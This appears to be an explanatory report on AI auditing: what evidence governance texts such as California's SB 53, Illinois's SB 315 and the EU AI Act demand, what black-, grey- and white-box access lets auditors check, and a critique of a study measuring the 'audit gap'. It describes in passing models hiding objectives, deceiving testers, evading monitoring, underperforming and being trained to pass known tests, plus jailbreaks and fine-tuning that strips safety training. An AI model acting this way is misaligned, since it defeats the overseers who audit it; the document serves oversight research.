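# What AI governance rules require as evidence, and what auditors can check

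## Claims, evidence and access in an AI audit

An AI audit is an independent party's check of an AI developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, which may be a law, an industry code or the developer's own safety policy. An audit provides assurance, meaning justified confidence for people who did not do the check themselves and mostly could not. Financial accounts, aircraft and food have had outside checks for decades, but developers of the most capable AI models have only begun to undergo them, mostly voluntarily. In September 2026, executives of six American technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document at the White House that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

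Suppose a developer claims that its new model will not help a novice make a biological weapon. A rule requires the developer to provide evidence, which an auditor then uses to decide whether to believe the claim.

Nobody could test the weapon claim as worded. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as weighing evidence against a specified claim, a scope (the system or components under audit) and criteria for calling the claim supported. Its example is an image classifier that must keep a required accuracy after a set amount of noise is added to the pictures. To be that specific, the weapon claim would have to state what the model's help is compared with, such as a search engine or a textbook, which novice is being helped, and how much time the novice has. It would also have to state whether it covers the bare model or the model behind the filters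 that screen the public's questions. If the auditor lets the developer settle all of this, the developer has partly decided the verdict before the auditor sees any evidence.

The public usually sees the evidence in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that publication lets outsiders scrutinise the test methods. They can do so only as far as the card describes those methods, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that developers often omit details of their methods and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators they used.

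A safety case requires more than a system card. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For the weapon claim, a system card might report the model's score on a biology test. A safety case would also have to explain why that score bears on what a novice could do, and support everything else the conclusion depends on, including that the filters work and that nobody can steal the model and run it without them. A critic can then challenge a particular step in the argument.

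### What each level of access allows

How thoroughly an auditor can test those steps depends on access. The usual terms for kinds of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which took "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from software testing and added "outside-the-box" for access to information around the model. Documentary access is a plainer name for that last kind.

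With black-box access the auditor can query the model and see its outputs, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Much can come of this. In April 2026 SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, had a week with two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the biological content filter on the interface switched off. On SecureBio's fixed question sets the model exceeded every human expert score. On tasks that required it to carry out work in steps, it did well but the results were less conclusive. After a result like this a developer can hardly defend the weapon claim by saying that the model is ignorant, and the claim comes to rest on the safeguards. (Whether expert-level answers would carry a novice through laboratory work is another matter, and a question set cannot decide it.)

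A low score would have been much less conclusive. The model might have refused or underperformed for some other reason, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends access to the model's written reasoning partly to distinguish such cases from a real limit on ability. The auditor might also have asked the wrong questions. Casper and colleagues stress that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so black-box testers rely on hunches about which ones matter and tend to miss jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and hidden triggers. A developer that knows the test can also train the model to behave well only on the tested cases. If the filter stays on, the tester cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one behind a good filter.

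Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a hundred attempts, an auditor who asks twenty times will miss it about 82 per cent of the time (0.99 to the twentieth power is roughly 0.82) and may well report that the model cannot produce it. A user who asks several hundred times will probably get it. An auditor who can see the probabilities can estimate the one per cent rate directly. This works best for short answers, because a long set of instructions can be worded in countless ways and the probability of any one wording means little. It also doesn't detect dangerous answers to prompts the auditor hasn't thought to try.

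White-box access is full use of the model's internals. The auditor can read its activations (the intermediate results of its computation), use its gradients (which indicate how a small change in the input would alter the output) and fine-tune it (train it further). All three help test the weapon claim. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training, so an auditor can remove the refusals and test what knowledge remains. Gradients help the auditor find prompts that look like gibberish but still defeat the safeguards, which a human tester would be very unlikely to find by chance.

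Activations can provide evidence that a model lacks the information it would need to behave in a certain way. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. Black-box tests can only produce conversations in which it did not. With white-box access, the auditor can train classifiers on the model's activations to tell whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the model probably does not represent the user's politics and so could hardly pander to them.

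White-box study is weakest when it finds nothing, because the classifier may be too simple to detect what is there. Casper and colleagues also conceded in 2024 that nobody could yet explain in detail how the leading models work inside. Even accurate findings may not apply to the system the public uses. Brundage and colleagues warn that the filters, tools and standing instructions around a model change after the audit.

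Documentary access is separate from this ladder. It covers training records, internal test results, code and, on some definitions, conversations with staff, but by itself it does not let auditors query the model. It can show things that querying cannot, such as whether the developer removed dangerous material from the training data, whether test questions leaked into that data and inflated or distorted the scores, and whether bad internal test results were left out of the system card. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, gives a current example in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone needs to confirm that continued training is not simply teaching models to evade the monitoring system, and METR considers this impossible in ordinary pre-release testing because it requires deep access to internal systems. Documents alone do not establish whether they are complete and honest. Brundage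 and colleagues expect audits at the lower of their proposed assurance levels to catch some mistakes, but think them less likely to catch deliberate deception.

Papers differ on what each level of access includes. *Expanding External Access* includes some fine-tuning in grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues do not. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records, but to none of the model's internals. The term "grey-box access" in a report is therefore not very informative unless the report also lists what the auditor had.

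### Who does the checking

Developers do most of the checking themselves. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes how their own teams may have full white-box access while outside researchers often work with black-box access, although outsiders and ordinary users also notice failures that controlled tests miss. Self-checking creates a conflict of interest familiar from other industries, because a company that wants to release a model on schedule also judges whether it is ready. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), accepts that outside assessment can add independence and expertise "where appropriate".

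Paid firms are one alternative. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company. Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to corporate customers, and NPR found no mention of the possible conflict of interest in either company's press release. Casper and colleagues warn more generally that a company that picks and pays its auditor can shop around for a lenient one, so lenient auditors get the work.

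Non-profit evaluators such as SecureBio and METR avoid some of this. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products "incentivize a cordial relationship" with them. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for access could lose that access by publishing a harsh report, even if the developer doesn't pay it.

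Some governments have their own testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which works on the science of such testing and began in November 2024, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the auditing, and prefer private auditors under public supervision, as in finance. Government and private roles already overlap. The European Commission has contracted a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI to help it track chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI, and SecureBio is supplying and developing the biological tests.

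### Bounded claims and absence claims

Some claims are much harder to audit than others, whoever the auditor is. A bounded claim is one that specified tests can settle, such as "With its filters on, the model refuses at least 99 per cent of the requests on this list." Anyone with the list and black-box access to the model can check that claim in an afternoon.

An absence claim states that a model lacks a property that testing might not reveal. The standard example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) rates output tests as sufficient to set bounds on bias and to show that a capability is present, but not to show that hidden objectives or deception are absent. The paper's reason is that a model that conceals such a property during a test leaves the same record as one that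 never had it.

Auditors now have to assess claims that something is absent. In November 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, took on the question of whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the four narrower claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A safety case would split up the question in the same way. The second claim is close to bounded once someone specifies the tests. Auditors would need training records to check the first, which no test of outputs would settle.

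The evidence needed for the weapon claim depends on whether an auditor is trying to show that a model has a dangerous capability or that it lacks one. One good demonstration can show that the model has it. To show that the model lacks it, the auditor has to substitute a bounded claim, perhaps that the model scores below some threshold on a named test, and then argue that the model performed at its full ability and that no untested prompt would do better. Most of the uncertainty is in that argument, and a headline score doesn't reflect it.

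### Compliance, truth and checkability

Whether a developer complied with the rule, whether its claim is true, and whether an outsider can check that claim are separate questions. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three. A developer that files every required document about the weapon claim has complied, even if its tests missed something and the claim is false. Another might break the rule by missing a filing deadline, even though its model is safe.

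The third question came up on its own with GPT-5.5, this time over cyberattacks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that would let users get around OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem, and its own external testing campaigns reportedly confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. AISI was unable to test that version properly, so outsiders had to take OpenAI's word. The claim may well have been true, and nothing in the episode suggests that OpenAI broke a rule.

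Seth and Sankarapu make the same distinction between legal sufficiency and the feasibility of verification. A developer may achieve legal sufficiency by attesting to its own conduct. The two define the audit gap, which concerns only the feasibility of verification, as the difference between the access needed to check a claim that a rule relies on and the access independent auditors have. They coded 21 governance texts using this definition.

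Financial auditing has an older "expectation gap" between what the public expects of auditors and what they deliver. Many people believe that a clean audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors have a more modest mandate. Clearer reports can narrow that gap because part of it is misunderstanding. They would do little to narrow the audit gap, because an auditor who has seen only a model's outputs can explain the limits of the work clearly and still be unable to tell whether the developer trained the model to pass the test.

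## What the laws, codes and accords ask developers to show

The size of the audit gap depends on which claims the rules rely on. Most governance texts enacted since 2019 require a developer to assess the risk that people will lose control of a model, document the assessment, and do whatever it has promised to do about the result. Seth and Sankarapu make these texts sound stricter than they are. They write that the texts require reviewable evidence of "the absence of hidden objectives", of resistance to the early signs of loss of control, and of limits on catastrophic capability. If their account is right, legislators have demanded something that no test of outputs can supply.

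### Loss of control in the American statutes

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its central term is "catastrophic risk", which the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

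Under this definition a hidden objective matters only as a reason to expect such an incident. The developer does not have to show that its model has none. (On weapons the definition is more helpful to an auditor. It leaves out information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, which partly settles what the model's help should be compared with.)

A large developer must also publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, and comply with it. The subjects include the thresholds for deciding that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, and the security of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. The last subject is risk from the developer's own internal use of its models, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer picks both the thresholds and the tests. If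 its framework promised only a week of black-box prompting, the developer could do that, conclude that its model is unlikely to circumvent oversight, and probably be in compliance.

SB 53's incident rules address deception more directly. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering that a model has used deceptive techniques to subvert its controls or monitoring. The rule applies only if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer whose monitoring is too weak to detect the deception has no duty to report it, because the duty depends on discovery.

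Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but shortened the reporting period to 72 hours. New York's RAISE Act also concerns catastrophic risk and has the same 72-hour reporting period. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees Illinois's law as a possible next phase of regulation because it adds outside verification to disclosure. The underlying claim about the model is the same in all three states.

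### Systemic risk in the European texts

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. None of these duties mentions hidden objectives. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's binding articles, mentions unintended problems of control relating to alignment with human intent, but recitals create no duties of their own.

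The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to what Seth and Sankarapu describe. The Code appeared in July 2025 and gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the chapter lists deception, misalignment and resistance to changed goals among the possible causes. Signatories have to examine a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. Before release, they send the European AI Office a report justifying their view that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

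Such a report resembles a safety case, and a good one would have to address the possibility that the model has a hidden objective. A developer might present white-box evidence that the model has no such objective, argue that it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm if it has one, or argue that monitoring would catch it in time. The last two arguments are still difficult to check, but they don't require proof that the model has no hidden objective.

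Seth and Sankarapu's opening example comes from a different part of the AI Act, Article 14(4)(c), and fits their claim poorly. The article covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can "correctly interpret" its output, taking account of the interpretation tools available. Seth and Sankarapu object that the article sets no threshold for how faithful an explanation must be and no method for verifying it. They add that a provider could satisfy the article with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to have influenced the result but reveal little about what the model computes.

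The complaint about vague drafting is fair, but Article 14(4)(c) does not require anyone to certify a model's hidden goals. A bank clerk who has to interpret a credit score of 0.7 needs to know what the number measures, how often such scores are wrong and for which applicants. An explanation of the model's internals might help with that, and so might a table of error rates. The article does not apply yet, because the EU's amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

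### Promises that become binding

Read literally, none of these laws requires proof that a model has no hidden objective. But a large developer can impose a similar requirement on itself, because SB 53 requires it to "write, implement, comply with" its own framework. If the developer commits in that framework not to use a model internally until it has ruled out sabotage of its safety research, the commitment contains an absence claim, and the developer has a legal duty to keep it.

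In California and Illinois, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. The rule covers a claim such as "our model has no tendency to deceive us", but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that ran respectable tests, found no such tendency and said so has therefore not broken the rule, even if the model was deceiving it all along.

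These rules favour companies that word their commitments cautiously. If a company promises to run five named tests, any competent auditor with the test records can check that it did, but neither the company nor its auditor knows how to fulfil a promise to exclude deception. Lawyers will presumably notice this, and companies may promise more procedures and fewer results in later versions of their frameworks. Auditors could then check a larger share of the commitments, but the public would learn less about the models.

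### Who reads the evidence

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that releases a model in the state to publish a transparency report with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card that contains this information is enough. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so, since the law requires it only to describe its approach to outside assessment. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

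State officials automatically receive little more. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes, the developer sends them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. SB 53 gives no official or auditor a right to query the model or read the full assessments. It does protect employees who disclose serious risks, and they may be the most likely source of information that the summaries omit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. Neither New York nor California requires an independent audit.

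One passage of SB 53 concerns outside checking. It directs the state's Department of Technology to review each year whether the law's definitions still cover the right companies and models, and to consider the "external verifiability" of whether a developer is covered. The legislature thus wanted outsiders to be able to tell whether a developer is big enough for the law to apply, but it set no such aim for what the developer reports about safety.

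Seth and Sankarapu criticize SB 53 for keeping the catastrophic-risk claims of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, while dropping the means of verifying them. SB 53 did drop the third-party safety determinations, but it includes civil penalties, which they also list as removed. The office of the Governor of California (2025) announced a civil penalty that the Attorney General enforces, and BillTrack50 (2025), a service that tracks legislation, gives the maximum as $1 million. New York's penalties rise to $3 million for a repeated violation, and Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the state's act expressly bars private lawsuits. These sums are small for companies that spend billions a year on computing, though a public finding that a developer misled the state might harm the developer more than the fine.

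The EU's arrangements give officials much more to read. A signatory of the Code sends the AI Office its full report on a model, and the public gets a summary at most. The Code also calls for "independent external evaluators" to test the model in addition to the developer's own staff. A signatory can do without them if the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process, or if the signatory looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exception could matter a great deal.

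Under the Code, evaluators should receive "appropriate" access. A general word like this is probably unavoidable, because the right access depends on the claim being evaluated. The problem is that the developer first judges what is appropriate. The AI Office can disagree afterwards, but an evaluator who thinks the access was too limited has no right under the Code to demand more, and can only refuse the job or complain in the report.

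### What an Illinois auditor will have to conclude

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of large frontier developers. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and it became law in July. A company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

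The auditor must conclude whether the developer "has substantially complied with the requirements of this Section", which include writing and following a framework, publishing transparency reports and sending summaries of internal-use risk to the state. The audit report must also describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. It must set out the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, so readers can at least see how much the auditor checked.

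The auditor's job does not include judging whether the developer's models are safe. If a framework sets weak thresholds and the company follows them, the auditor should find that it has substantially complied. The auditor may recommend improvements, but where there are deviations, the recommendations concern the company's processes for complying with the law.

The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is the one rule that might require the auditor to check whether a claim is true. It belongs to the same section, so an audit of compliance with the section ought to cover it. The auditor could then check whether a system card's claim about weapons is accurate. But because the rule excepts reasonable statements made in good faith, the auditor would usually only need to establish that the developer had grounds for the claim and did not hide contrary results. This requires access to internal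 test records and staff. Such an audit may catch a company that hid a bad result, but it won't reveal an honest mistake that everyone in the company shared.

Auditors under the Illinois Act must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" are an established body of rules. Accountants also have general standards for examining whether a company has complied with a requirement, which an auditor could use to check signatures, dates and procedures. These would be little help in judging whether a test for sabotage was any good. Frontier AI has no settled standards for that, so the first auditors will have to rely heavily on "best practices" that they and the developers are still working out. The Act does require the auditor to have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in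 frontier model safety.

The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal. These conditions protect valuable secrets, but they also make it harder for an auditor to compare thousands of pages of test results or to have a colleague elsewhere check the analysis.

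The Act does not mention query access, weights or activations. Whether a model counts as a necessary "material" is arguable and probably depends on what the developer promises in its framework. If it promises that every model will undergo a sabotage test before staff can use it, the auditor needs the test logs, the dates and the name of whoever approved the model, but not the model itself. If it promises that a safeguard will block a certain share of attacks, the auditor has a decent case for trying some attacks. The auditor can ask for access and record in the report what it did not see. A developer that refuses risks a claim that it failed to have the required audit, which only the Attorney General can bring. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

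The Act's independence rule bars either party from having a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The Act does not define a financial interest. The rule clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it excludes a consulting firm that sells the developer's products to its own clients, as Accenture does for Anthropic. The developer also chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year.

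Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Act guarantees those officials only a redacted version, although its public-records provisions cover the possibility that they may hold an unredacted one. The developer keeps the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

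Illinois will let a developer comply with a federal law in place of its own act, but only if the federal rules include audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. Congress could therefore not displace the audit under this provision by passing a law that required disclosure alone. (It could still override state law expressly.)

### The European Commission's power to open a model

The European Commission has the broadest power to inspect a model, which it exercises in two steps. In the first, set out in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), the Commission may request the documents a provider has drawn up under the Act and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement and notes that a provider can be fined for an incomplete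 or misleading answer.

The second step is to evaluate the model itself. Under *Article 92* (European Commission, 2026), the AI Office may do this if the documents are insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets other software query a model, so the article alone left some doubt about how much access the Commission could get to the model's internals.

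The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) removed most of that doubt in July. The access may extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and the means to inspect and modify its state during an interaction. It can include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". This is full white-box access, in addition to the power to demand documents. The provider must also make sure that technical limits don't materially impede the evaluation. For example, it could not grant access but allow too few queries an hour for the evaluation to be completed.

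The Commission may require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could learn the test from the logs and train a later model to pass it. Evaluators who depend on a developer's ordinary interface have to trust the developer not to do this.

The European rules matter for the audit gap because they show that legal access to a model's internals is possible, though they do not make it routine. The Commission has to adopt a decision for each request, state its purpose and keep the access appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. Article 92 does not entitle evaluators hired by the developer, or university researchers, to the same access. The Commission also needs people who can use what it obtains, since having a model's weights is not enough to determine whether the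 model has a hidden objective.

The Commission can appoint independent experts for this purpose. In judging their independence it must consider, among other things, whether they have had a contract with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically exclude them. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it by working with the companies that make them, so the most experienced candidates may also have the most ties to declare. Providers can submit reasoned objections to an expert's appointment.

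The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, it can act before it opens formal proceedings. If it makes an initial finding that a provider has infringed the Act, it can order interim measures to address a risk of serious damage, including keeping the model off the market.

The Commission could use these enforcement powers from August 2026, and it sent information requests that month. Such requests produce documents and answers, but the Commission needs a separate decision under Article 92 to access a model.

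### Schemes without compulsory audits

California has started to regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to hire one. SB 813, one of two laws Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how it will designate "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to engage one or undergo an audit as a condition of operating in the state. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also calls the framework voluntary.

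SB 813 gives developers a modest incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The agency must also convene working groups on those standards, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Their work could eventually give Illinois auditors something firmer than "best practices". But SB 813 gives verification organisations no right of access, so they would have to negotiate with the developer for whatever their methods need.

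The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with state law without registering, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, and members of the public can report misconduct. California does not yet require AI audits, but Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards future audit requirements.

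The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. Meta, Nvidia, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It includes a pledge to use an external auditor and also covers internal controls and a committee of the company's board. President Trump described the accord as morally binding, but it has no legal force, and what an outside evaluator may see under it depends on a contract with the company.

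Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 as a testing kit that companies can apply to their own systems. It turns principles such as fairness and robustness into software tests, and adds a questionnaire about the company's processes. Seth and Sankarapu consider it the best match between claims and evidence among the regimes they examine closely, because many of its claims are narrow enough for a test to settle. The kit does not show whether a model has hidden objectives or is deceiving its testers. The company decides whether to use the kit and who sees the results.

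South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has been legally binding since January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They must report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents and send officials to inspect the premises. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines. The Act is less explicit about what officials can access than the Commission's new list, which includes weights, source code and employee-level access.

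### The texts side by side

| Text | Property of the model | Evidence accepted | Who sees it | Can outsiders compel access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic risk | State-of-the-art evaluations, documented adversarial testing, risk assessment | AI Office | Yes: the Commission and its appointed experts, under Articles 91 and 92 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(c), from December 2027 or August 2028 | Output that overseers can interpret correctly | Technical documentation and instructions for use | Regulators; users receive the instructions | Yes: national authorities can demand documents and, in limited cases, source code |
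| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Four risks, including loss of control | Report justifying the remaining risk, usually with external evaluation | AI Office; a summary at most for the public | Not under the Code, but the Commission keeps its powers under the Act |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, including evading control | Published framework and summaries of assessments | Public; state officials receive summaries on internal use | No right to inspect the model |
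| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None prescribed | Voluntary assessments; audits by registered auditors | Mainly the client | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Catastrophic risk | Published framework and disclosures | Public and state officials | No audit requirement |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Catastrophic risk, including evading control | California-style documents and an annual compliance audit | Auditor sees unredacted material; public and state receive redacted reports | Auditor is entitled to necessary materials; the Attorney General enforces |
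| Singapore AI Verify | Fairness, robustness and similar principles | Software tests and a process questionnaire | Whoever the company chooses | No |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Safety risks over the system's life | Risk assessment and risk-management records | Ministry of Science and ICT | Ministry can demand documents and inspect premises |
| White House Accord | No measurable threshold | Internal controls and work with an external auditor or evaluator | Depends on the contract | No |

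## A study that measured the gap across 21 governance texts

In May 2026 Seth and Sankarapu published an attempt to measure the audit gap across laws, codes and principles from Europe, Asia and North America. They read the texts, or summaries of them, but did not test any models. They estimated the access each text assumes and compared it with the access outside evaluators usually get. They found at least one shortfall in every text they rated. But their ratings don't follow their own definition of the gap, and the result depends heavily on claims they attribute to texts that don't make them.

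### The definition and the scale

For each text i, Aᵢ is the level of access that the text's accepted evidence implicitly requires, and Vᵢ is the level that independent verifiers can currently obtain. The audit gap is the interval between the two and exists only when Vᵢ is below Aᵢ. For example, if a law accepted only evidence taken from a model's activations, Aᵢ would be grey-box. The law would have a gap if independent verifiers could only query models.

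The scale's five levels of access are, in order, behavioural (black-box), documentary, grey-box, white-box and "state-embedded", in which officials inspect under statutory authority. Seth and Sankarapu credit the scale to Casper and colleagues, but they made documentary access one of its levels and added the state-embedded level.

The changes matter because the definition depends on the order of the steps. On the new scale, an auditor who has training records but can't query the model ranks above one with unlimited queries, although only the second can observe the model's behavior. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks access by how close it would bring an auditor to rebuilding the system from scratch. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because queries give concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. The top step is also odd because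 it describes who inspects rather than what they can inspect, and an official with statutory authority may still receive only a PDF.

Seth and Sankarapu use one rule to set Vᵢ for all the texts. Vᵢ is the highest level routinely available to four evaluators (AISI, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) under their voluntary agreements with developers in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that this requires judging what a verifier ought to be able to get in ordinary practice.

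A text is green if Vᵢ is at least as high as Aᵢ. It is amber if Vᵢ is lower but "structured access" could close the gap. Structured access goes beyond queries but is limited by contracts and secure computing. A text is red if the tools verifiers now use at scale could not close the gap.

### Two texts through the procedure

Seth and Sankarapu code a text in four steps, identifying what it explicitly requires, what would have to be technically possible for the requirement to make sense, what evidence the text accepts, and what access that evidence assumes. They then choose the colour.

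The software tests and questionnaire in Singapore's AI Verify rely on the assumption that metrics set in advance can capture properties such as robustness and bias. The accepted evidence is the test results and the questionnaire answers. A third party can reproduce the test results by querying the system, so the access level is behavioural. Seth and Sankarapu rate the claims that the tests settle as green, but add amber because the kit does not settle claims about hidden objectives, deception or whether a model's goals stay stable over long tasks. The amber seems harsh, because it marks Singapore down for claims that the kit leaves out.

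California's SB 53 explicitly requires a transparency report covering catastrophic-risk assessments and the reporting of critical incidents within 15 days. Seth and Sankarapu reason that the report means little unless developers can establish that a model gives no extra help with weapons, shows no early signs of loss of control and has bounded capabilities as an agent. The law accepts the developer's own reports as evidence, which assumes access to behavioural tests and documents. Seth and Sankarapu code the law red because nobody with that access could verify the claims they think it requires, including the absence of hidden objectives. They don't mention hidden objectives in any of the four steps of their working, only when they choose the colour.

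### The result

| Evidence the text accepts, as coded | Rows | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural only | 9 | 8 amber; Singapore green and amber |
| Behavioural and documentary | 5 | 4 amber; SB 53 red |
| Behavioural with some grey-box, state or company-internal access | 3 | 3 amber |
| Documentary with some grey-box | 1 | EU AI Act, Articles 14, 16 and 43, red |
| White-box and documentary | 1 | California's vetoed SB 1047, red |
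| No level given | 2 | 1 amber; 1 without a colour |

Sixteen of the 21 rows are amber and three are red. The inventory includes binding statutes, voluntary codes, a United Nations resolution and the companies' own safety frameworks. The EU AI Act has two rows. Seth and Sankarapu count 17 texts as new since 2019, but one of them, the United Arab Emirates' AI strategy, is dated 2017 in their reference list.

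The study tested how far its result depends on judgement by changing the colours of five debatable amber rows: South Korea, India, the UK, the EU's Code of Practice and the Council of Europe's AI convention. Moving these rows towards green for bounded claims still left a gap on the absence claims, and moving them towards red widened it.

This test could hardly have failed, because it changes the colours but keeps the assumption that produces the gap, that each text relies on absence claims. A more informative test would have dropped that assumption for every text that doesn't contain such claims. Seth and Sankarapu also miscount the red rows as four, apparently because they count SB 1047 twice.

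### Where the colours come from

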